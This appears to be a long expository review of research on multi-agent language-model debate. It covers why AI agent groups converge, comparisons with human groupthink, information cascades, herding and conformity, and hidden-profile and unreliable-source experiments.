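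Most of this happened early. Between 70% and 90% of the debating groups made no changes after the first exchange. Over the last several rounds, the groups wrote about eight million tokens, while their results moved by half a point.

### Reading messages about a different problem

An agent that reads its peers' messages also has a longer prompt to deal with, which may affect its answer whatever the messages contain. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the two effects with an additional control. Ten copies of a model answered difficult questions over three rounds. In one condition, each copy read the other nine's reasoning about the same question. In another, it read reasoning about unrelated questions. In the third, it saw only its own previous answer. A vote of the ten copies was then right this often:

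| | Reasoning about the same question | Reasoning about other questions | Own previous answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam questions | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

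In all six rows, agents did better working alone than reading their peers' messages, although the difference for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens. Qwen did better in maths when it read messages about unrelated problems than when it read messages about the one it was solving. The unrelated messages contained sound arithmetic, which may have helped a little.

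The extra control shows that Ministral's collapse in maths had two causes. Reading unrelated messages lowered its score by 17 points, so much of the drop came from having any other reasoning in the prompt. Reading messages about the same problem lowered it by another 11 points. In 96 of the 100 cases that the group solved when its agents worked alone but not when they debated, at least one agent had the correct answer before the debate began.

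Only relevant messages made Qwen and Llama agree more. In maths, an average of 73% of Qwen agents gave the most common answer when they worked alone, compared with 71% with unrelated messages and 84% in debate. Longer prompts alone therefore don't explain the rise in agreement.

Groups of Qwen agents that revised their answers alone improved as much on the maths questions as groups that debated. A single agent got 26% right at its first attempt, so comparing debate only with single answers would have made it appear to more than double accuracy.

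Bertalanič and Fortuna also asked the agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On the maths questions, the agents rated their confidence at 100 for between 78% and 96% of their first answers, and confidence was barely related to correctness, so weighting these models' answers by stated confidence is unlikely to produce the improvement that *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* predicts.

### Stronger models and mixed groups

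The main experiments by Choi, Batra, Bertalanič and their colleagues used copies of small open models, so their figures may not apply to the leading commercial models of 2026. The few tests with stronger models gave mixed results. In a preliminary run by Bertalanič and Fortuna, Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6% in maths after debate and 63.0% working alone. On average, 96.5% of its debating agents gave the same answer. But Qwen3-8B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 90% on the exam questions after debate, compared with 87% working alone and 86% in a vote on the first answers. It changed its answers much less often than the other models. The test had only 100 questions, so a difference of 3 points could easily be chance.

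The effect of discussion may depend as much on the kind of answer as on the model. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small groups of agents discussed estimates and agreed on a value. In all four domains tested, combining these values was more accurate than averaging a much larger number of independent estimates from the same models. Each group's agreed value was also closer to the truth than the mean of its three opening estimates, which is good evidence that discussion improved accuracy beyond what averaging alone would have done.

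However, requiring agreement can make a group less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports on panels of three AI judges that deliberated after hearing a debate. When the judges had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during deliberation. Panels that simply voted after the debate were significantly more accurate than those that had to agree.

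Mixing different models may reduce the problem, because their first answers should differ more. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical agents. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. However, three agents debating for three rounds were no more accurate than a vote among nine separate answers from one model.

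Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, combined GPT-4o-mini with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On general knowledge questions, a group with one of each improved from 58% before debate to 63% after it, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 83%. A group with one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%. Bertalanič and Fortuna's mixed teams also had inconsistent results. Debate raised the score of a team combining Llama and Ministral from 50% without debate to 62% in maths, but lowered it from 55% to 48% on the exam questions.

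None of these mixed-group results show how often the agents were unanimously wrong, compared with the same agents reflecting alone. The agents in these tests also all received the same question and no private information, so the results provide little evidence about groups whose members each hold different facts. Anyone who relies on a mixed panel of current models would have to measure how often it is unanimously wrong and compare that with the same models reflecting alone.

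## How far human groupthink and herding explain AI groups

Groups of AI agents that discuss a question usually end up agreeing, often on the answer most of them gave at the start. Human groups do this too, and psychologists and economists have studied why for decades. In PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, researcher Giordano De Marzo argues that a century of work on conformity and group polarization is "directly usable" for predicting how groups of AI agents will fail.

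An explanation of why people agree helps explain agreement among AI agents only if the agents agree for the same reason. For example, a secret ballot may bring out objections in a committee whose members agree because they are afraid to object, but if a panel agrees because its members are copies of one model, they will still give the same answer in a secret ballot.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis made the word "groupthink" famous in 1971. In *Groupthink*, he asked how President Kennedy's very capable advisers could have approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, a disastrous landing of US-backed exiles in Cuba. He argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, for example, objected to the invasion in a memorandum but kept quiet at White House meetings. Robert Kennedy took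 him aside at a party and told him not to press his objections any further.

Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They put pressure on anyone who dissents, censor their own doubts, and assume that everyone agrees because nobody objects. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the rest. Ramon Aldag's article *Groupthink* (2022) describes the conditions that Janis thought produced these symptoms. The group has to be close-knit, though that isn't enough by itself. Groupthink is more likely if the group is also cut off from outsiders, has members with similar backgrounds, has a leader who pushes one option, lacks a methodical procedure, or is under stress.

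Janis thought that members of a close group worry less about being punished by the others for speaking up, but stop criticising the group's ideas even in their own thinking. Once the group is unanimous, each member is likely to take that as a sign that the belief is true. A user makes the same mistake by counting answers that AI systems copied from each other as independent.

Groupthink theory is more popular than its evidence warrants. Janis built it from a handful of historical cases, most of them fiascos. According to the publisher McGraw Hill, Jeanne Longley and Dean Pruitt objected in 1980 that half of the symptoms were unrelated to seeking agreement, and that a theory shouldn't be "a grab-bag of phenomena". Aldag describes a 2000 experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. The results supported two and were significantly in the opposite direction for seven.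 In another study, closeness made members more willing to dissent, not less. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, was more favorable and credited the theory with stimulating useful research. Introducing the same journal issue, Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, noted that its contributors had reached the full range of opinions from the same evidence.

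Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GILCID*, tested groups of language-model agents for groupthink, drawing on Janis's theory and on experiments with people. Their five measures cover groupthink and three phenomena that often accompany it: polarization (the group ends up more extreme than its members began), the "spiral of silence" (people who think they are in the minority stop speaking up), and pressure to conform. Interaction changed the agents' decisions and the positions they expressed, in ways that resembled human groups. The type of task, the size of the group and the presence of authority all affected the result. Lin and colleagues also propose two ways to reduce the harm without retraining the models.

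This is good reason to expect AI groups to converge and fall silent much as human groups do, but it is weaker support for Janis's explanation. Janis later wrote that practically all of the symptoms have to be present, not just a few, along with the conditions and the expected consequences. Psychologists also knew about conformity and silence long before 1971, from Asch's experiments among others, so finding them doesn't confirm the rest of the theory.

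AI groups may also lack the usual causes of these effects in people. The standard explanation for the spiral of silence in people is fear of isolation. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, argue that this fear can't explain the effect in language models, which in their view have no emotions or social anxiety. The evidence for polarization is less certain. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes an experiment with four conditions that research on people predicts should increase polarization, such as giving agents a desire to express their values. Agents given that desire discussed more, but none of the four conditions clearly made agents more extreme.

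### How an information cascade works

Groups can also converge without pressure or loyalty, because each member learns from what the others did. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of how such learning can go wrong.

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question one after another. Yes and no are equally likely at the start. Each agent has a private piece of evidence, such as a document that only it has read, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each sees the earlier agents' answers but not their evidence, and gives whichever answer is more probable. If the two are equally probable, it follows its own evidence. The order might go like this:

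| Agent | Its private evidence | Odds of yes from earlier answers | Odds after adding its evidence | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 to 1 | 7 to 3 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | 7 to 3 | 49 to 9 | Yes |
| 3 | No | 49 to 9 | 7 to 3 | Yes |
| 4 | No | 49 to 9 | 7 to 3 | Yes |
| 5 | No | 49 to 9 | 7 to 3 | Yes |

The first two answers reveal the evidence behind them, because each agent would have said no if its evidence had pointed that way. The third agent's evidence points to no, but it can't outweigh the two earlier answers, so the agent says yes. The fourth agent knows that the third would have said yes whatever its evidence was, so it learns nothing from that answer. It and every later agent are therefore in the same position as the third.

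Someone who treated the five answers as independent would be 98.6% confident in yes. Someone who understood the procedure would count only the first two answers and be 84% confident. Someone who could read all five pieces of evidence would find two for yes and three for no, and would be 30% confident in yes.

*Steering the Herd* (2025) gives the general condition for a cascade. Let b be the probability of yes based on the earlier answers, and q the accuracy of the next agent's evidence. If b is between 1 − q and q, the agent's answer reveals its evidence. Otherwise the agent gives the same answer whatever its evidence, and b stops changing. In the example, b is 84% after two answers, which is above the q of 70%. An agent whose evidence was 90% accurate would still follow that evidence, so better evidence can break a cascade.

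Without such an agent, making the line longer doesn't help. A cascade will almost certainly start eventually, and it will settle on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. If 101 agents each reported only their own evidence, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

This argument doesn't depend on human psychology. The agents all reason correctly, and each is more likely to be right than if it had relied on its own evidence alone. The argument should therefore also apply to AI agents that weigh evidence sensibly, as long as they answer in turn, see earlier answers but not the evidence behind them, and each know something the others don't. A chain of AI reviewers with different files could meet these conditions. Copies of one model with identical prompts mostly don't, because they have little private evidence that could be lost in a cascade. If they agree, shared training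 is a more likely reason.

### Runaway popularity

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied herding in people with Music Lab, an online experiment published in 2006. Participants could download any of 48 unfamiliar songs. Some saw how often earlier participants in their own group had downloaded each song, and others saw no counts. When participants could see the counts, the songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict, and a song with an arbitrary early lead could become a hit.

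In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 13 AI models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this without seeing how many recommendations each song had received. The researchers also ran 16 separate worlds of 720 agents each, where agents could see these running totals. Eight of these worlds also listed the most recommended songs first.

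In every model, visible counts pulled the recommendations away from what agents chose independently. On the researchers' measure, this divergence averaged about nine times the human figure when titles were in random order, and four times when they were in order of popularity. For all 13 models, when titles were ordered by popularity, a song's popularity among the first 30 agents predicted its later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. The combined recommendations of 720 agents therefore reflected much of what the first 30 chose.

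Human herds also recovered better. Hashemi and colleagues split each world in half and checked whether recommendations in the second half were closer to the independent ranking. With people, they were closer in 15 of 16 worlds. With AI models, the direction varied, and the average change in popularity-ordered worlds was close to zero. The researchers can't rule out that the AI groups would have recovered in a longer experiment.

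More capable models herded less. In popularity-ordered worlds, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as large. So the averages across all 13 models probably overstate the problem for the leading models of late 2026. But even the models that herded less didn't reliably correct themselves.

The comparison with people is rough because participants in Music Lab listened to songs and downloaded them, whereas the agents read lyrics and recommended songs. The human data also came from an experiment 20 years earlier that used different songs.

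It isn't clear that these were information cascades in the economists' sense. There was no correct song to choose, and agents could recommend only songs they had chosen to read. A song with an early lead could keep it because more agents read it, even if none of them took popularity as evidence of quality. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, the effects shrank but didn't disappear. The finding probably matters most for systems where agents also read only some of the options, such as a group that shares a ranked reading list. If all the agents cite the same source, that may only be because they noticed it first.

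### Predicting a cascade from one agent

Sociologists often explain why some fashions and rumours spread widely by assuming that each person has a threshold, and joins in once enough of their contacts have. A person's threshold is hard to measure because researchers can't put the same person in the same situation hundreds of times, but they can easily do this with an AI agent.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told a small Mistral model how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and asked whether it would share the post too. They asked 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of those accounts that had shared it. They used the answers to predict how far a post would spread in a network of 1,000 such agents.

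The predictions closely matched full simulations, including how many agents had to share a post at the start before it reached most of the network, but only if the measurements accounted for how many contacts an agent had. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. Predictions that used only the fraction of contacts that had shared a post went wrong, especially in networks where some agents had far more contacts than others.

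A post's content mattered most when few of an agent's contacts had shared it. When one of three contacts had shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it 82% of the time. For the other three posts, about migration and defunding the police, the rate was at most 23%.

Threshold models therefore apply well to AI agents, but a single threshold doesn't describe an agent. How an agent responds to four peers may not predict how it responds to forty, or how it responds on another subject. Baumann and Starnini's agents also had an unusually simple task. They had no memory and were told to maximise engagement, not to find out whether a post was true. To predict a real debate, an evaluator would also need to measure how an agent responds to arguments and to its own earlier answers.

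### When a slight bias becomes a consensus

Human groups develop shared norms without anyone imposing them, and physicists have used equations for magnets to describe the process. In a magnet, each atom tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat knocks it out of line. Okawa (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents choosing between two options in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*.

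Let m be the group's average opinion. It is +1 if everyone chooses the first option, −1 if everyone chooses the second, and 0 if the group is evenly split. In a simplified form of Okawa's model, the average after the next round is

m(next) = tanh((c × m + b) / T)

Here c is the combined pull of the other agents' answers, b is each agent's own bias, and T is the amount of noise. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and +1. Okawa uses an AI model's temperature as T. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words.

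For small values, tanh(x) is almost equal to x. If the agents have no bias, a slight lean of m therefore becomes about (c / T) × m after one round. When c is smaller than T, the lean fades away. When c is larger, it grows from round to round until most of the group agrees. Adding a very slight bias, with b / T = 0.05, gives these results in a large group:

| Pull of the peers relative to noise (c / T) | Where the group settles |
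|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | 52.5% to 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 55% to 45% |
| 1.5 | 94% to 6% |

An evaluator who tested one agent would hardly notice a preference of 52.5%, but the group in the last row looks almost unanimous. In a small group, chance makes the threshold less sharp and can even lead the group to favour the option its members slightly disliked.

Okawa's experiments broadly fit this pattern. In one, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents chose stock portfolios together. In another, groups of six agents judged which of two AI-written answers was better. At low temperatures, the groups settled on a biased consensus within one or two rounds. The agents choosing portfolios concentrated on US stocks, and judges running on GPT-3.5 favoured answers that GPT-3.5 had written. The low-temperature groups also performed worse than groups at higher temperatures.

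Low temperature strengthens the effect of influence, but it also makes each agent more consistent by itself, so some of the agreement would have appeared without any discussion. The bias still grew once the agents began reading one another's choices, which suggests that influence contributed. But when Okawa estimated how strongly different models conform, using a task about gender stereotypes, the estimates for the GPT models were negative, as if they tended to move away from their peers. This makes it hard to see conformity as the main cause of the consensus that GPT-4.1 Nano reached on the same task.

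Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek ended up less biased than groups of three identical agents. Okawa's model also predicts this, because agents that differ in bias and conformity don't all tip at the same point.

### Larger groups can be more reliably biased

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied the naming game, which researchers have used to study how people form conventions. Two agents, picked at random from a group, each choose one of two words. If the words match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Nobody asks the whole group to agree, but it usually does eventually.

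The groups often agreed on a word that the agents hadn't preferred at first. Sometimes a group strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes it developed one that they lacked, and sometimes it reversed their preference. When choosing between "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Flint and colleagues know of no earlier naming-game model that produces such reversals. In standard models, each agent has a fixed bias, whereas a language model's preference changes with the contents of its memory.

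Size had a large effect. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups settled on "African" this often:

| Agents in the group | Share of runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few early matches can decide the outcome by chance. In a large group, these chance effects average out, and the agents' shared way of responding to past encounters determines the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

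A larger group of AI agents is more likely to end up with the bias its members share, because their independent errors average out and the shared bias remains. Condorcet's theorem uses much the same averaging to show that a larger group is more likely to be right. Getting the same answer every time the group is rerun is therefore not good evidence that the answer is unbiased, and a test with three agents may miss a bias that would show up with a hundred.

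However, Flint and colleagues simulated most of the experiment, using choice probabilities they had measured from each model. They also made agreement itself the goal, and neither word was correct. Agents rewarded for correct answers might behave quite differently. The human comparison works best for AI agents that have to settle on something arbitrary, such as a file name or a format, where their agreement may be useful but isn't evidence of anything.

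### Moral judgments in pairs and threes

People who discuss a moral dilemma together tend to become more willing to harm one person to save several. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents do the same. Six models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model gave its ratings alone, and then in groups of two or three copies of itself that discussed the dilemma for up to six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment.

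All six models rated harming one person to save others as more acceptable in groups than alone, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. The shift appeared in personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone to their death to save five others, where being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch.

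This shift looks like the human one, but the models' ratings suggest that it had different causes. Keshmirian and colleagues also used a questionnaire that separates three possible reasons for the shift: caring more about consequences, caring less about moral rules, and being readier to act. Earlier research with the same method found that people in groups care more about consequences. The AI groups instead gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between friends and strangers, depending on the model. These are patterns in the models' ratings, not observations of how they reason.

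The groups had several rounds of discussion and instructions to agree, while the solo models only gave their own judgment. A solo model that reconsidered its rating six times might have shifted too, so measuring how much the other agents contributed would require a control in which solo models reconsider their ratings. Until someone runs one, a unanimous moral verdict from three copies of a model is better treated as one model's view under particular instructions.

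### What the comparison with people leaves out

Human problem-solving groups often agree too quickly because objecting is awkward. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (European Conference on Information Systems, 2026), Knop, Hendriks and Sturm compared human groups with groups of language-model agents by analysing the role of each contribution to the discussion. When an agent asked the others for their opinions, they agreed rapidly and skipped the stage where people typically criticise and develop a proposal. The researchers call this an "affirmation-first" dynamic. It did damage similar to that of social pressure in human groups, but didn't seem to result from such pressure.

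A good human chair asks for opinions to bring out doubts. In these AI groups, asking had almost the opposite effect, so a transcript in which one agent invites comments and the rest approve is poor evidence that anyone looked for problems.

AI agents may have no career or friendship to protect, but some of Janis's conditions describe them rather well:

| Condition for groupthink in people | Counterpart in a panel of copies |
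|---|---|
| Close bonds between members | None that anyone has demonstrated |
| Stress and low self-esteem | None that anyone has demonstrated |
| Members with similar backgrounds and views | Nearly identical members |
| Isolation from outsiders | Yes, if the agents can't look anything up or consult other models |
| A leader who pushes one option | Yes, if the prompt or a chairing model favours an answer |
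| No methodical procedure | Depends on whoever sets up the panel |

The last four conditions concern how a group is put together, and the evidence for them in people is also stronger. In 1989 the psychologist Clark McCauley found that isolation, similarity and a leader who promoted a solution predicted groupthink, but closeness did not. The parts of the theory that apply most easily to AI may therefore be those that were correct for people.

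AI agents may also converge because companies train models to be helpful and agreeable, a cause with no exact human equivalent. Models often favour an answer that agrees with the user's stated view even when that view is wrong, and they may treat other agents' messages similarly. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) offers some indirect support. In its simulated societies, agents with highly agreeable personalities converged, while highly neurotic ones remained in two stable camps. This shows that agreeableness can produce convergence, but not that it explains why ordinary assistants converge. Hu and Qu's experiment suggests a simpler cause, that agents adopt an answer largely because it is in their prompt.

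"Groupthink" is a fair name for the outcome when AI agents agree too readily and examine the alternatives too little. The term is misleading if readers take it to mean that the agents suppressed their doubts to stay on good terms. The agents may have had no doubts, in which case encouraging them to speak freely will accomplish little.

The difference also affects which remedies are likely to work. Janis pointed out that Kennedy relied on almost the same advisers in the Cuban missile crisis as in the Bay of Pigs a year and a half earlier, and that better procedures were enough to improve their decisions. The new procedures let the advisers use the different knowledge and doubts they already had. Janis also recommended giving the same question to several separate groups under different leaders. Separating groups of one AI model also keeps them from influencing one another, but they are still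 likely to make the same mistakes.

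## Telling an exchange of evidence from going along

Keeping agents apart stops them from influencing one another, but also from sharing useful information. Sometimes agents that never talk have almost no chance of finding the right answer.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, and that East Town lies through a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't:

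| Agent | What only this agent knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. No agent can work this out alone, so a vote on their first answers would almost certainly send people to the wrong place. If the agents talk and then all choose North Hill, their agreement rests on a combination of facts that no agent had when it first answered.

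Discussion can also help agents that all have the same information, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. An agent that would never have thought of a proof may still follow it or find a mistake in it. Agreement after discussion can then be better evidence than agreement between agents that worked separately. But an agent that accepts an answer after checking it gives the same answer as one that merely goes along with it.

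### What a follower's agreement is worth

Philosophers have argued about this problem with human experts in mind. As Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. He objected to simply siding with the larger group, giving the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them give a novice no more reason to believe him than he gives alone.

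Goldman's argument uses a likelihood ratio. Suppose agent X says "yes", and agent Y, having read X's message, says "yes" too. The evaluator has already counted X's answer, so Y's answer has to be judged with X's taken as given:

ratio for Y = P(Y says yes | X says yes, and yes is correct) / P(Y says yes | X says yes, and yes is wrong)

If Y repeats everything X says, the ratio is 1, as in the earlier example of copied answers. But Y doesn't have to be that slavish for its agreement to be worthless. If it repeats X's answer 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is still 1. With an X that is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, different kinds of Y give these results:

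| What Y does | Agrees when X is right | Agrees when X is wrong | Ratio | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats X | 100% | 100% | 1 | 70% |
| Repeats X 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 1 | 70% |
| Checks X's answer and catches half the mistakes | 100% | 50% | 2 | 82% |
| Answers without reading X | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 84% |
| Checks X's answer and catches most mistakes, with a few false alarms | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 92% |

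In the last row, Y has read X's answer, and its agreement is stronger evidence than an independent opinion would be. This holds only if Y is better at checking answers than at finding them. It also depends on what Y would have done if X had been wrong, which a transcript of one successful discussion can't show.

### Coady, Lackey and Barnett

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea. But he argues that an opinion can add support even when it depends on other opinions. He thinks Goldman's formal argument against this relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. Coady thinks this matters for rumours too, which Goldman had used to illustrate repetition that adds no support.

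Jennifer Lackey pursued this point in 2013 by asking how one person comes to follow another's opinion. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), explains her argument using the example of a logic exam. Beth and Chad give one answer and Anna gives another, but Chad copied from Beth. If Chad first considered whether Beth was reliable, or looked for mistakes in her answer, Lackey calls his reliance autonomous, and his agreement adds some support. If he would have copied anybody, his agreement adds nothing, but Lackey says that he then isn't Beth's intellectual equal, so we can dismiss his opinion without a special principle about dependence.

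Lackey's point holds even for a follower that can't judge the question. Suppose X is equally likely to be a good agent, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right 50% of the time. Y looks up X's record and repeats X's answer only if the record seems satisfactory. Y always approves a good agent and approves a poor one half the time. If Y repeats the answer, there is a two-thirds chance that X is a good agent, so the answer has a 77% chance of being right (2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 50%), compared with 70% before Y's check.

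Barnett agrees that such a follower can add support, but points out that the support comes from Y's favourable assessment of X. An evaluator who already knows that Y checked X's record and approved of it has that support before Y answers, and shouldn't count it again when Y repeats what X said.

Barnett holds that a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty, even if neither person copied the other. In one of his examples, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. Another person, who is equally reliable but goes by head movements, reaches the opposite verdict. An onlooker should be undecided, because the millions were all bound to give the same answer and so count as one opinion. When copies of an AI model get the same prompt, one copy's answer can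 often be predicted from another's with near certainty.

Goldman, Lackey and Barnett disagree less than it first appears, since all three can accept the ratio, however they describe the follower. Goldman allowed that someone who hears another person's reasons, considers objections and finds that the objections fail can add support. Lackey would call that person's belief dependent but autonomous, while Barnett would call it only partly dependent.

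Dependent sources can even be better than independent ones. Barnett imagines two students who are each right five times out of six. If they work independently and agree, their answer is right 96% of the time. If their strengths are instead complementary, so that they are both right on two thirds of the questions and disagree on the rest, they never share a mistake, and any answer they agree on must be right. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, also note that dependence can be an advantage, which people tend not to realise.

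Pilditch and colleagues also argue that existing Bayesian methods can't represent even a small network of sources that talk to one another. The ratio works well for one agent reading one message, but when five agents exchange messages over several rounds, testing the whole procedure on questions with known answers is safer than multiplying ratios.

Two copies of a model may each check an answer carefully and make up their own minds, yet still miss the same mistake. The philosopher Jack Wright distinguishes deciding autonomously from having a different perspective, and criticises an earlier proof by Finnur Dellsén for treating autonomy as if it were probabilistic independence. Wright thinks autonomy and different perspectives are both valuable because they allow more varied criticism, which makes a mistaken consensus less likely.

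### When the shared facts point the wrong way

Psychologists have used puzzles like the one about North Hill since the 1980s. They call these puzzles hidden profiles, because the facts that everyone shares favour a wrong option and the facts that support the right one are divided among the group's members. Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks whose first version appeared in 2025. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks. The researchers kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it when they had all the facts and rarely solved it when each had only its own share of them.

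| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with every fact from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Fifteen models, all 65 tasks | 8% to 22%, depending on the model | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |

The agents hardly ever chose correctly before discussion, which helped a good deal. Even so, most of them still ended up wrong on questions that a single agent with all the facts would usually have got right. They could use a decisive fact once someone had mentioned it, but they settled on what they all knew without asking what the others might know. Larger groups did worse. A simple structured procedure for communicating improved the results substantially.

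Anthropic ran a similar test in August 2026 with newer models. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two investments or two properties, and then voted for one. Each model went through 400 episodes. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of them, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly close to 100% of the time.

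Most of these groups did considerably worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Anyone who knew that the shared facts were misleading would have done better by choosing the option the group rejected. But the researchers designed the tasks to mislead, and facts that everyone knows usually point to the right answer. A user who sees only the group's answer can't tell whether the shared facts were misleading.

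The two tests gave conflicting evidence on whether better models solve the problem. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. In Anthropic's test, groups of more intelligent models did better. Mythos 5 did so much better than the other models that the failure doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of letting language models talk to each other. It still made the wrong choice in about one episode in seven, on questions that were easy for an agent with all the facts.

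### Why more suspicion doesn't solve it

Agents that pool facts have to believe things they can't verify, so false reports can mislead them. Anthropic tested this separately with a listening agent that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts had said.

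As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies, one that averaged all the reports, including the liar's, and one that ignored a scout completely once two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the ideal result than older ones.

Suppose a developer tried to improve these results by making the agents more suspicious of any report that doesn't fit with the rest. This would help in the scout test, where the odd report out is usually the lie, but it would do harm in a hidden profile, where the odd report is the fact that decides the question. An agent that hears about the dam from only one colleague, when everything else favours West City, would become more likely to dismiss it. Making the agents more trusting would cause the opposite problem.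 Anthropic therefore argues that no single setting for trust can fix both failures.

The two cases differ in whether the other agents were in a position to know. If two scouts have seen the same road and contradict a third, their reports are evidence against the third's, but the silence of three agents about a dam they had no means of observing is not evidence. Agents can therefore be sceptical in one case and receptive in the other, and Mythos 5 did the best of the models in both tests. Someone reading a transcript in which the group overruled a lone dissenter can apply the same distinction by checking whether anyone contradicted the dissenter's fact or the others merely outvoted it.

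### The same answer for different reasons

If agents have exchanged evidence, their reasons should become more alike, or at least fit together. Wang and Yang (2026) tested this on medical questions in *The Consistency Illusion*. In one of their examples, three agents correctly recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat, but each explains the drug's effect by a different mechanism. The three mechanisms are incompatible, so at most one agent can be right about why the drug works.

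Their measure, CARA, covers only agents that chose the same answer. It splits each agent's explanation into steps and matches every step with the closest one in another agent's explanation. One program scores how similar the matched steps are in meaning, and another flags contradictions. Wang and Yang used three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B and one round of debate. They also tried a structured version, in which each agent had to state a claim, name the medical fact behind it, and say whether it agreed with a specific claim by another agent. The agents could switch answers only if they saw a more compelling fact or found an error in their own reasoning. On the harder of the two question sets, the results were:

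| | Matched steps that contradicted each other | Similarity of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Before ordinary debate | 14.4% | 0.801 |
| After ordinary debate | 5.4% | 0.769 |
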